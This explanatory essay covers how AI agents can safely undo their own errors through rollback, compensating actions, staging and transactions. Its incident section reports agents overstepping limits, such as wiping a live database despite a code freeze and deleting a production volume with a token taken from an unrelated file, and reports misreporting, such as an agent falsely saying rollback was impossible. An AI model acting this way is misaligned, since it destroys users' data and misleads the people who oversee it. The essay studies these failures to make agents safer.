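# Making AI agents' self-correction safe with rollback and compensating actions

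## What does it mean for an agent to undo its own mistake?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. Through those tools it can delete files, change database records, start cloud servers, spend money and send messages, and some of these actions will be wrong. Agents often attempt *self-repair*, which means acting on their own initiative to correct errors they have made in the world.

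For more than forty years, database engineers have worked on the related problem of what to do when a series of changes goes wrong partway through. Their standard answer is the transaction, a group of operations that takes effect completely or not at all. Where a transaction is impractical, they write compensating actions, which offset a permanent change as a refund offsets a charge. Developers now apply both ideas to agents, but how well they work depends on what the agent changed and who controls the thing it changed.

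### The agent loop

In September 2025, the software developer Simon Willison settled on a working definition of an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Anthropic's 2024 guide *Building effective agents* describes agents similarly, and adds that they need "ground truth" from their environment at each step, such as the result of a tool call, to judge their progress.

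The model inside the loop produces only text. Other software does the acting, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* lays out the cycle:

1. An application sends the model the user's request, along with a description of each available tool and the inputs it takes.
2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs. In a sample from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the tool is `get_weather` and the inputs are San Francisco and Celsius.
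3. The application runs the operation. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers run it instead.
4. The result goes into the conversation, and the whole conversation goes back to the model.
5. The model requests another tool or finishes with an answer.

The model receives only a tool's description and result, never its code. So if a booking tool returns "success", the agent has no other evidence that the booking was made unless it calls another tool to check.

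An *effect* is a change that a tool call makes outside the agent's own context, such as a deleted file or a sent email. Some effects occur on a machine that the agent's operator controls, such as a laptop or a sandbox (an isolated environment for the agent). Others occur in systems that belong to someone else, like an airline's reservation database or a customer's inbox. Many calls have no lasting effect. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 75% of agent turns left behind nothing that a later recovery would need, because the agent was reading files or doing something equally harmless.

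It is often impossible to tell which kind a call is from the call itself. Shell commands made up 60% of the tool calls that Wu and colleagues recorded on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A command to run a Python script looks the same whether the script rewrites a directory, starts a background process or prints one line.

### Context and world

Running a tool lengthens the agent's conversation and may also change something outside it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) represents the agent's state at time t as a pair, (Eₜ, Wₜ). Eₜ is the epistemic state, which is the agent's context, with everything it has read and concluded so far. Wₜ is the world state, which is the changes the agent's actions have caused in the external environment.

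Software can always roll E back, because E is data. It deletes everything after a chosen point, and the model's next call starts from the shorter text. No method is this general for W, where what can be undone depends on the action. An agent can delete a file it created, and can perhaps cancel a ticket it booked for a fee. If it sent an email, it can send a correction, but then the recipient has two emails. Zhai and colleagues argue that this limit comes from the available actions and not from the model, since a better planner can't unsend a delivered email either. That seems right for effects that already exist, but a better planner can still cause fewer of them, or leave the irreversible ones until last, as they recommend.

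A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of state from which execution can resume. Ordinary execution can't go back, so an agent that notices an old error can only append corrective actions. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint at each decision and lets the agent jump back to one of them. Each checkpoint, dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ), contains the model's context cₜ and the environment's state sₜ. The model chooses a step uₜ from cₜ. The environment then moves to sₜ₊₁ and returns an observation, which becomes part of the next context, cₜ₊₁.

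The s in that checkpoint is much smaller than Zhai and colleagues' W, though, because it covers only the files in the agent's working directory. Zhuang and colleagues state that AgentRewind cannot undo network requests, calls to external services or other changes outside those files. Any checkpoint has such a boundary, and effects outside it remain after a rewind.

Restoring only one half of the pair causes other problems. Wu and colleagues took 50 Terminal-Bench tasks that an agent had completed in a clean run, injected one crash at a random point in each, and tried several ways of resuming. They ran the experiment once by replaying the recorded actions and once with a live model.

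| What came back after the crash | Tasks solved, replay | Tasks solved, live model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |
| Nothing (start again from scratch) | 100% | 100% |

Restarting the task worked every time but multiplied the median completion time by 1.81 in replay and 1.55 with the live model. Restoring both the conversation and the files was not enough for many tasks, because they also depended on running processes that the crash had killed.

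In the live column, the model did better than blind replay when only the conversation was restored, presumably because it could rebuild some of what was missing. When the files were restored as well, it did worse than replay. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agent may notice the missing state and take corrective actions that disturb the run further. The experiment shows that improvised repair can help or hurt, but it tested crashes rather than agents' own errors, so it is only suggestive about self-repair.

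Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a rewind command that can restore the conversation, the code, or both. The command tracks edits made with the agent's file-editing tools but not changes made through shell commands, so restoring the code can leave some of the agent's changes in place. Anthropic's version for developers who build their own agents offers a file rewind that leaves the conversation intact, so the context still describes edits that no longer exist on disk.

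*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed around this hazard. When the system restores an earlier state, it keeps general lessons from the abandoned attempt, such as which routes failed and why, but drops claims about the current situation because the restoration has made them false.

### Revising an answer is a different thing

Researchers were already using "self-correction" to mean something other than undoing an action. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses the term for a model revisiting its own answer, critiquing or verifying it, and generating a revised one. The "intrinsic" kind uses no outside feedback, while other kinds draw on search results, program output or a human's comments. All of them change only text, so a bad revision leaves someone with a worse answer, but the original is still available.

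Yu and colleagues distinguish information-level correction, which adds advice or feedback to the context, from state-level recovery, which restores the environment. An agent that writes "I should have booked the 14th" has made an information-level correction, but the hotel reservation is still for the 13th.

Errors in the world are also easy to miss. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected errors that agents made on their own during simulated tasks, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly injected faults. In its example, an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line. The tool returns a success message because the request was valid from the phone company's side, so nothing in the context marks the step as an error.

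Dokme and colleagues then restored the state just after each error, let various models continue from there, and scored separately whether the agent corrected the effect, whether it finished the task, and, where there was a user, whether it told the user. Agents often succeeded on one measure and failed on another. In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, 84 continuations passed the task's own test, but 40 of those left the original error in place, including a duplicate payment that a benchmark checking only the finished task would have missed. In τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation, Llama-3.3-70B was given a description of the error and guidance on fixing it. It corrected 26% of the errors but never achieved a complete recovery, which also required finishing the task, obeying the service policy and telling the user.

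### A trip that fails halfway

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an agent that has to book a flight, a hotel and a car. The flight and hotel bookings succeed, but the car booking fails. Suppose the flight cost $400 and is refundable, the hotel cost $300 and charges $50 for cancellation, and the agent still has to send a confirmation email. The traveller has paid $700 for the flight and hotel but has no car.

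Both bookings have *committed*. A commit is the point at which a change becomes permanent or visible to others. Before committing, a system can *abort*, ending the operation so that none of its pending changes take effect. If a single company kept flights, hotels and cars in one database, it could put all three bookings in one transaction, and the failed car booking would abort the others with no charge and nothing to cancel. In the example, the airline and the hotel committed separately, and the agent can reach their records only through the tools they offer.

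*Rollback* means discarding changes and returning to a recorded earlier state. An agent can roll back an itinerary file in its own workspace if it has a checkpoint from before it wrote the file, but it can't roll back the airline's records. The literature often uses the term more loosely. Perera and colleagues have a routine named "Rollback" that cancels bookings, and *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, uses the word for reverting a stored fact, unwinding a half-finished workflow and undoing a payment. The survey found rollback to be the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and rollback of external effects rarer still. The narrow meaning makes it easier to see why, because restoring a checkpoint removes the change, whereas a cancellation adds a second event and leaves the first on record.

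So what can the agent do about the car?

The agent can *retry* by sending the same booking request again. That works if the rental company's server was briefly overloaded. It is safe if the request is *idempotent*, meaning that performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. Cancelling a particular reservation is normally idempotent, but booking a car normally isn't. (Zhai and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for actions that leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file.) If the booking succeeded but the confirmation never reached the agent, which is called a *lost acknowledgment*, the traveller already has a car and the retry books another. An *idempotency key*, a label sent with the request, guards against this by letting the server recognise a repeat and avoid performing it twice.

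If retrying fails, the agent can *continue by another route*, for instance with a different rental company or a train. This keeps the $700 of finished work. It also assumes that the traveller would accept a train, and the context may contain no evidence about that.

The agent can instead *compensate* by taking a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets the effect of a committed one. Cancelling the flight returns $400 and cancelling the hotel returns $250, so the traveller gets back $650 of the $700. The missing $50 is *residue*, which is whatever remains changed after a rollback or a compensation. The two companies' records of the booking and cancellation are also residue, though these are unlikely to matter. If the developer had paired each booking in advance with a cancellation to run whenever a later step failed, the bookings would form a *saga*, a sequence of separately committed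 steps, each with its own compensating action.

The email needs no compensation because the agent hasn't sent it. *Staging* means preparing an effect but holding it back until someone or something has checked it. A simple example is keeping the confirmation email as a draft until all three bookings are made. If the agent had sent a message after each booking, the traveller would now have two confirmations and need a third email to explain them.

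Finally, the agent can *stop and report*. It leaves the flight and the hotel as they are, tells the traveller what succeeded, what failed and what cancelling would cost, and waits. Anthropic's 2024 guide describes agents pausing for human feedback when they run into a blocker.

Perera and colleagues put these responses in a fixed order. Their failure handler retries if the error looks temporary, waiting between attempts, and then has a language model look for an alternative tool. If neither works, it compensates the completed actions and writes an account of what happened into the agent's context. The order makes sense as a default because it tries to save the existing bookings before cancelling them. It is less obviously right for this trip, since a traveller who could easily take a taxi would rather keep the flight and the hotel than pay $50 to cancel both. The handler writes its report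 only after the cancellations, too late for the traveller to choose the taxi and keep the bookings.

Whether the agent should ask before it repairs anything is a harder question. Dokme and colleagues require the agent to tell the user about an error but let it fix the error without first getting agreement. They argue that the fix restores the user's own state and that asking takes an extra turn. That is reasonable for switching off roaming on the wrong line, but it suits the hotel case poorly, because cancelling the room costs the traveller $50 and does not restore their original state.

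## Why is self-repair riskier than an agent's ordinary work?

Making an agent ask before every repair is worth the delay only if its repairs are riskier than its other work, and they probably are. An agent that has just made a mistake has probably misunderstood something about the system, and the same model must then diagnose the mistake. Repairs often use commands such as delete, reset and restore, which do a lot of damage when the diagnosis is wrong. They can also destroy the backups and logs that a person would need to fix the damage, and the agent may never report that it attempted a repair.

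The evidence supports special caution about repairs that delete or overwrite things. There is much less evidence that self-repair in general needs such caution, and agents often fix small errors well.

### What the agents were doing when they deleted things

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software, to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software companies. According to SaaStr, the agent got empty results from some database queries, "panicked" and ran commands that wiped the live database, which held 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 on companies. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent could reach the live data because Replit then used a single database for development and production.

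The agent next told Lemkin that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried it anyway and it worked, according to his posts in the AI Incident Database. Replit documentation quoted by The Stack said that rollback covered database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Either way, the false claim could have done more harm than the deletion, since a user who believed it would have abandoned recoverable data.

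On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a test copy of a system) when it hit a credential mismatch, which it decided to fix by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one deletion request. The volume held production data, Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

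When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation is weak evidence because models compose such accounts after the fact, though it is consistent with what happened.

Crane believed the backups were gone too, because Railway stored them in the volume they were backing up, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab later explained that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reported that PocketOS had its data back two days later. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, and the company has now extended this to the interface the agent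 used.

About a month later, Railway customer danniel-porto described a similar incident in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* The customer had asked Railway's own agent why a database had crashed. The agent suggested that the volume was corrupt, then appeared to erase it and create a new one. According to Railway's automated reply, both changes had the status "Discarded" and had never taken effect. This agent had also chosen deletion based on a guess, but Railway makes it stage destructive changes for the user to review.

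None of these agents was clearly correcting its own mistake. A better example comes from Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. While trying to undo its own error, the agent mistook the developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

The largest deletion by number of files happened during a clean-up. In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to rebuild a test copy of a project without touching the originals. The copy contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the developer's live files, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). Developpez.com's *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* reports that the agent had written its own clean-up script. The script followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files, of which the developer wanted to delete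 only some 7,300. The other 48,218 were live files, deleted in 103 seconds according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. All three reports rely on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

Other agents caused similar losses in the course of ordinary work:

- William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. It deleted a year of constitutional law notes and the current syllabus, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported in November 2026.
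- Claude deleted a developer's 700 GB home directory while it was testing safeguards against deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.
- A user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. Jack Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, an essay on recovering from agents' errors, retells the story from a post that the user later deleted. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as a success and moved each file to a folder that did not exist, which destroyed the files one by one.

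| Incident | Action that caused the loss | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Ran destructive commands after empty query results | Repair of an apparent fault |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a volume to fix a credential mismatch | Repair of a fault it came across |
| Claude Opus 5 backup | Wiped a directory to undo an error | Self-repair |
| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Emptied a test copy that pointed to live files | Clean-up |
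| Baude's notes, November 2026 | Deleted files during a renumbering task | Ordinary work |
| 700 GB home directory | Deleted files during a test of safeguards | Ordinary work |
| Gemini CLI | Moved files into a missing folder | Ordinary work, then a failed repair |

Only one of the seven losses came from self-repair in the strict sense. Two more came from agents that met a problem and tried to remove it, which is closely related because the agent also acts on its own diagnosis without being asked. The list isn't enough to establish a rate, because nobody knows how many repairs agents attempted over the same period or how many ordinary tasks they finished safely, and reporters pick the most dramatic cases.

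### Acting on a wrong picture

Vanlightly argues that the faults behind an agent's mistake also undermine its attempt to fix that mistake. In the Gemini case, the agent's context wrongly listed a string of moves as successful, so every plan it could form from that context started from a false premise. When the user asked it to reverse the moves, it looked for the files in a folder that had never existed.

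The best measurements of what agents do after a mistake come from Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They collected 2,518 agent runs, of which 1,851 were command-line tasks, 565 were software repairs and 102 were analyses of biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. For the command-line and software tasks, each of the remaining steps was also labeled correct or incorrect.

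| Type of task | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Command line | 5.3% | 58.1% |

So mistakes cluster heavily, as we would expect from Vanlightly's argument. Some of the clustering would appear anyway, because hard tasks produce more mistakes throughout and an agent that builds on a wrong file makes a further mistake with each step. Rahman and colleagues also did not separate repair attempts from other steps, so their figures show that agents are much less reliable just after a mistake, but not that a repair is worse than anything else the agent might do then.

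Rahman and colleagues tested whether agents that recognise a mistake are more likely to recover from it. They had judge models read what each agent wrote after its first mistake and record whether it ever acknowledged going wrong. They counted a run as recovered if the agent still solved the task.

| Type of task | Recovered, mistake noticed | Recovered, mistake not noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 76% | 76% |
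| Command line | 18% | 16% |

Noticing an error made almost no difference. The gap between the rows is far larger, and Rahman and colleagues attribute it to feedback. In software repair, a failing test exposes the error and a passing test confirms the fix, whether or not the agent describes what went wrong. Command-line tasks provide less such feedback, so an agent can know something is broken and still not find a fix that works.

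Rahman and colleagues call their recovery findings directional because the samples are smaller than in the rest of the study. Agents also mostly noticed mistakes after an error message, and caught them unprompted in only about one run in seven. If the mistakes that produce error messages are harder to recover from, the comparison could hide a benefit from noticing them. Still, an agent saying it has found the problem is a poor reason to let it run a dangerous fix.

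Handing the diagnosis to a different model doesn't make it reliable. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models, none of which had produced the software or command-line runs, to find the first mistake in each failed run. The best scores were 26.8% on software repair, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 32.3% on command-line tasks, by GPT-5.5. Models often came close. GPT-5.5 placed 48.7% of the software mistakes within three steps of the correct step, but a repair aimed three steps away from the real error can easily change the wrong thing.

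This weakens the argument that self-repair is risky because a model is judging its own work, since models reviewing runs they had not produced also struggled. Scout, a small model that Rahman and colleagues trained to find mistakes, did better than the much larger general-purpose models. Diagnosing a failure from a long record seems to be hard in itself, and adding a second general-purpose model is not enough to solve the problem.

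The agent that made the mistake is also handicapped by its context, which already presents the bad plan as work in progress. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that agents took prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% when the researchers planted an unsafe course of action in the agents' context and told them to continue.

### Deletion as a shortcut

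Deleting something and starting again is often quicker than working out what is wrong with it. The PocketOS agent could have looked for the right credentials or asked for them, but it deleted the volume instead, presumably because that seemed to avoid the credential problem.

Rahman and colleagues also audited their runs for safety, including runs that had passed their tests. A keyword scan picked out candidate actions, and a judge model classified each as safe or unsafe based on the whole run. The judge flagged 65 actions as unsafe in the 2,518 runs, about one per 39 runs. None of the 65 was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. The most common were file overwrites (19), data deletions (17) and database destruction (13).

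Many of these actions happened under pressure, late in a long run, when the agent was trying to free up resources. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it cleared the largest directory it could find. That directory contained the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks, but the agent still passed the task. Another agent deleted the packages installed in its own environment.

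These actions look a lot like repairs, but Rahman and colleagues did not count how many were, so the audit can't show that repair accounts for more than its share of unsafe actions. The totals also depend on the judge. One found 3 solved runs with an irreversible, destructive action, and another found 14.

The audit shows why such actions are easy to miss. Of the 65 unsafe actions, 54% had been labeled as correct steps, presumably because the deletion cleared the obstacle and let the task continue. A reviewer who checks only whether each step advances the task will approve many of them.

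### Losing the means of recovery

An ordinary mistake usually leaves the backups intact. If an agent writes bad data into a table, last night's copy of the table and the log of the agent's actions still exist. A careless repair can delete both, which makes the original mistake permanent. This seems to be the strongest reason for treating repair separately, because the worst outcome of a repair is worse even if repairs fail no more often than other actions.

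Agents can destroy such records, although in the incidents they mostly did so outside self-repair. The September clean-up script deleted the file contents and history that Git, a version-control system, had saved on the developer's machine. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the data to restore the files. One agent in Rahman and colleagues' audit killed the process recording the agent's session.

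The users who got their data back had a copy somewhere the agent's commands did not reach. Railway had offsite backups, Replit had its platform's rollback, and Baude recovered the notes through Dropbox, which keeps deleted files on its own servers for a time. But the Git data was on the same machine as the files it protected, and the script deleted both.

Restoring a backup can also do harm, because it replaces newer data with older data. Crane, who thought three months of records were permanently lost, loaded the old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were still paying through Stripe, the payment processor, but no longer had accounts in the restored database. Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to fix. The complete data then came back. Crane's choice was reasonable given what Railway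 could say at the time, but it shows that people also make repairs based on mistaken beliefs about what has been lost.

### Repairs that nobody hears about

SaaStr accuses the Replit agent of trying to conceal what it had done, but concealment was not typical of these incidents. After deleting the 48,218 files, Claude Code told the developer to stop and read its message, and admitted the damage in words quoted in the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *'I broke something'*. Baude's agent blamed its own carelessness. The PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken, but only after Crane asked.

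Agents that simply fail to mention a mistake are probably a bigger problem than agents that deliberately hide one. In about 84% of the failed software and command-line runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the final step looked correct, so a user who checked only that step would have seen nothing wrong. Repair makes this worse because it tends to remove the symptom, such as an error message or a missing record, that would have led somebody to look. A user who never learns of the first mistake has no reason to check what the repair changed.

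### Agents do fix many of their own errors

Abdelwahab claims that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, sometimes making things worse, where a person would stop and ask for help. But agents often fix their errors themselves. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReInBench, a dataset built from 1,259 recorded runs in which agents used websites and desktop applications. The dataset contains 1,403 errors, of which the agents resolved 725 (52%) without outside help.

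The runs came from two existing collections. In one, agents edited documents and spreadsheets and worked across several applications. In the other, an agent carried out tasks on websites. Two language models independently marked the errors and recoveries, and three researchers then checked every annotation. For each error, they wrote down what the screen or the tool's response would have to show for the error to count as resolved. An agent could resolve an error by reversing it or by finding another valid route.

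| Model running the agent | Tasks | Errors resolved without help |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop and browser | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop and browser | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop and browser | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Websites | 32.8% |

Recovery took a median of two steps on desktop and browser tasks and three on websites, although the slowest took 78. After recovering from one error, agents resolved 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run, compared with 47.5% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked, though some types of error may be easier to fix.

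All four models are well behind the current frontier. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 64.4% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43.8%, so current models may well do better than both. A rule that made agents stop after every error would prevent many successful recoveries, most of which take only a few steps.

In Duan and colleagues' worked example, however, an agent looking for a flight types "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, notices at the next step, and eventually reopens the airline's site. In other errors, the agent goes back and forth between pages without learning anything. Such errors change little or nothing outside the agent's context. Fixing them is self-repair only in a loose sense, and doesn't show that an agent can safely clean up a database.

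Recovery in ReInBench also means only that the particular error went away. Duan and colleagues did not check what else the agent changed. If an agent fixed a wrong cell by reverting the whole spreadsheet and lost an hour of the user's edits, the original error would still count as resolved. In addition, 172 of the 725 recoveries had no identifiable point at which the agent recognised its error, so a person reading the record might not realise that the agent had corrected anything.

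Agents that fixed individual errors did not always finish the task either. They completed 60.0% of the runs in which they resolved every error, 18.0% of those in which they resolved only some, and 20.6% of those in which they resolved none. This helps reconcile ReInBench's results with those of Rahman and colleagues, who found that agents recovered from their first mistake in only 30.5% of runs. Rahman and colleagues counted a recovery only if the agent finished the task, which is much harder than removing one error.

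### Error handling in conventional software

Programmers faced a version of this problem before agents existed. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan et al., 2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five distributed data systems, including Cassandra and HBase. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of those, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it incorrectly. Some of the faulty handlers were empty or contained only a note to finish them later.

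The usual explanation is that error-handling code seldom runs and developers seldom test it. When it does run, the system is already in an unusual state. The same is true of an agent's repairs, but developers also can't test these beforehand because the agent makes them up on the spot. Error handlers are fixed code, and Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests would have exposed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic cases.

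The 92% is the share of catastrophes that involved bad error handling. It doesn't measure how often error handling leads to catastrophe. These systems are built to survive routine faults, so the failures that become catastrophic are bound to be ones their handlers did not contain. The list of agent incidents has the same limitation. The study supports testing recovery paths much more thoroughly, but it does not show that software would be better without them.

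### When a repair that usually works should wait

An agent should not decide whether to repair something on the likelihood of success alone. It also matters how much a wrong repair would cost and how easily the agent could ask. Suppose that a repair is wrong with probability q, that a wrong repair adds a loss of D, and that asking first costs A and always produces the right answer. If the repair turns out to be right, its own cost is the same whether or not the agent asked. So the agent should go ahead without asking only if

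q × D < A.

Suppose the agent from the earlier example has booked the $300 hotel room for the 13th, but now concludes that the traveller needs it on the 14th. Suppose also that it is right 95% of the time in situations like this. If it changes the booking and is wrong, the traveller pays $50 to cancel the correct room and another $50 to cancel the new one. By then the original room costs $450, $150 more than before, so the total loss is $250.

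The expected loss from acting without asking is 0.05 × $250 = $12.50. If a short message to the traveller takes $5 worth of time and attention, the agent should ask, even though its repair would be right 19 times out of 20. Skipping the question would make sense only if the repair were right more than 98% of the time.

Larger stakes raise that threshold quickly. If a wrong deletion would cost a company $50,000 and asking an engineer costs $50, the agent needs to be right more than 99.9% of the time. An undo lowers the threshold by reducing D. If the hotel would reinstate a cancelled room for free within an hour, and the traveller would see the change in that time, D shrinks to almost nothing and the agent can go ahead.

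Asking can also add to the losses if the mistake is still doing damage, as when an agent has started servers that run up charges by the minute or is repairing a cloud outage. A then includes everything lost while the agent waits for an answer. In such cases it may be best for the agent to take a small reversible step at once, such as pausing the servers, and to ask before deleting anything.

The hardest part is estimating q. Duan and colleagues built a system that predicts, at the moment of an error, whether the agent will resolve it unaided. They tested it on 238 errors from the three desktop models. It caught 74.7% of the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to resolve, 64.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58.9% for Kimi K2.5. It beat the other methods they tried, but it still missed at least a quarter of the errors that each model never fixed, and would have left the agent to handle them alone.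 That may be tolerable when the error is a city name in the wrong box, but these detection rates are far below the 99.9% that the deletion example requires. For actions like deletion, it makes more sense to reduce D, by making the action reversible or holding it back, than to rely on predicting when the agent will be right.

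## When can an agent's actions be made all-or-nothing?

An agent's actions can be all-or-nothing when everything they change is in a system that keeps the old version and controls when the new one takes effect. Databases have worked this way for decades, and some file systems and sandboxes now offer agents something similar. The agent or its user can then discard a wrong repair before it does lasting harm. But most actions an agent takes through another company's tools fall outside any such system, and a transaction doesn't protect against a bad decision that passes every check.

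### The four properties of a transaction

Suppose Alice has $500 in a bank account, Bob has $100, and Alice sends Bob $200. The bank's database has to lower Alice's balance to $300 and raise Bob's to $300. A transaction protects these changes in four ways.

- *Atomicity* means that both changes happen or neither does. Without it, a crash after the first change would leave Alice with $300 and Bob with $100, and $200 would have vanished.
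- *Consistency* means that the transaction leaves the data obeying its rules. If the bank forbids overdrafts, a $700 transfer from Alice fails because it would take the balance to −$200. The database can enforce only the rules that someone has given it.
- *Isolation* means that simultaneous transactions don't corrupt each other. Suppose Alice also pays Carol $100 at the same moment, and both transfers read Alice's balance as $500. One writes $300 and the other then writes $400, so Alice has sent $300 but is only $100 poorer. With full isolation, the result is the same as if the transfers had run one after the other, and Alice ends up with $200.
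- *Durability* means that once the database confirms the transfer, a crash can't erase it.

In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), Gray described atomicity, consistency and durability, and traced them to contract law, where a deal binds all of the parties or none. Theo Härder and Andreas Reuter added isolation in 1983 and named the set ACID.

### Undoing half a transfer

A database can undo an unfinished transaction because it keeps a *write-ahead log*, a running record of every change. Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, in *ARIES* (1992), set out an influential way of using one. For Alice's transfer, the log might look like this:

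| Record | Change | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice's balance | $500 | $300 |
| 2 | Bob's balance | $100 | $300 |
| 3 | Commit | | |

The database has to save each log record to disk before it writes the corresponding change there. If it overwrote Alice's balance on disk before saving record 1, a crash could leave $300 there and no trace of the $500. The database also waits until record 3 is on disk before it reports the transfer as complete.

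Suppose the power fails after record 2 reaches the disk but before record 3 does. When the database restarts, it takes three steps:

1. It reads the log and finds that the transfer has no commit record.
2. It reapplies any logged changes that are missing from the data, including those of the unfinished transfer, so that the data matches the log.
3. It works backwards through the unfinished transfer, returning Bob's balance to $100 and then Alice's to $500.

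If record 3 had reached the disk, the database would skip the undo, and Alice and Bob would both have $300.

A second crash can interrupt the undo, so some of its steps may run twice. This is harmless when the log holds whole values, since setting Alice's balance to $500 twice still gives $500. But a log can also hold operations such as "subtract $200", which let several transactions update the same number at once. Undoing the subtraction means adding $200, and adding it twice would leave Alice with $700.

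ARIES prevents this with *compensation log records*. Whenever the database undoes a change, it logs the undo too, along with a pointer to the next change that still needs undoing. Suppose it has taken the $200 back from Bob and logged that step when the power fails again. After the next restart, it finds the compensation record, follows the pointer to Alice's change and undoes only that. It never undoes a compensation record, so it can't reverse its own repair. Each page of data also carries the number of the latest log record applied to it, which keeps the database from applying the same record twice. (Despite the name, these records are not compensating actions, because the transaction they undo never committed.)

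An agent that repairs data by hand usually has no record of the old values or of which changes it has already reversed, so if something interrupts it halfway, it has to work out its progress from the current data. Working inside a transaction gives it both records. The agent can also set *savepoints*, markers within a transaction that let the database undo recent changes and keep earlier ones, so it need not lose all its work to one bad statement.

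### Actions that a log can't undo

Gray divided actions into three types, according to what has to happen if the transaction aborts.

| Type | If the transaction aborts | Gray's examples | In the trip example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Nothing needs undoing | Work on temporary files | Scratch notes comparing fares |
| Protected | The system can and must undo it | Ordinary database updates | A row in the agent's own bookings database |
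| Real | Nothing can undo it | Dispensing cash, moving an airplane's wing | The confirmation email |

The $400 flight booking is harder to classify. It is a protected action in the airline's database until the airline commits it, but the agent normally hears back only after that, so for the agent it is a real action. Cancelling the booking would be what Gray calls a compensating transaction, like paying an underpaid worker the difference.

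A system has to defer actions with visible real-world effects until the transaction commits, so that an aborted transaction leaves none behind, as Virginia Tech course slides on *The Transaction Concept* explain. The agent can defer the confirmation email this way. *Cordon* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's whole task, releasing outside effects only after checking the task as a unit. The bookings are harder to defer, because the agent needs to know whether it can get a car before it decides to keep the flight and the hotel.

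### Two-phase commit

Databases have a protocol for this situation. When changes are spread across systems with separate logs, one system could commit while another fails. *Two-phase commit* prevents that by having a coordinator collect everyone's agreement before anything becomes permanent:

1. The coordinator asks each participant to prepare. A participant that agrees first saves enough information to commit or abort later, even after a crash, and keeps the affected data locked.
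2. If every participant agrees, the coordinator records the decision to commit and tells them all to go ahead. If any participant refuses or fails to answer, the coordinator tells them all to abort.

For the trip, the airline would hold a seat and the hotel a room. When the rental company refused, the airline and hotel would release their holds. The traveller would pay nothing, whereas cancelling the completed bookings costs $50.

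A participant can't back out once it has agreed. If the coordinator crashes before announcing its decision, the airline can't sell the seat to anyone else until the coordinator recovers. Airlines have little reason to give a stranger's agent that much control, so most public booking tools commit each request immediately. Some companies offer temporary holds, but if one expires after other parts of the trip are confirmed, the trip is half-booked again.

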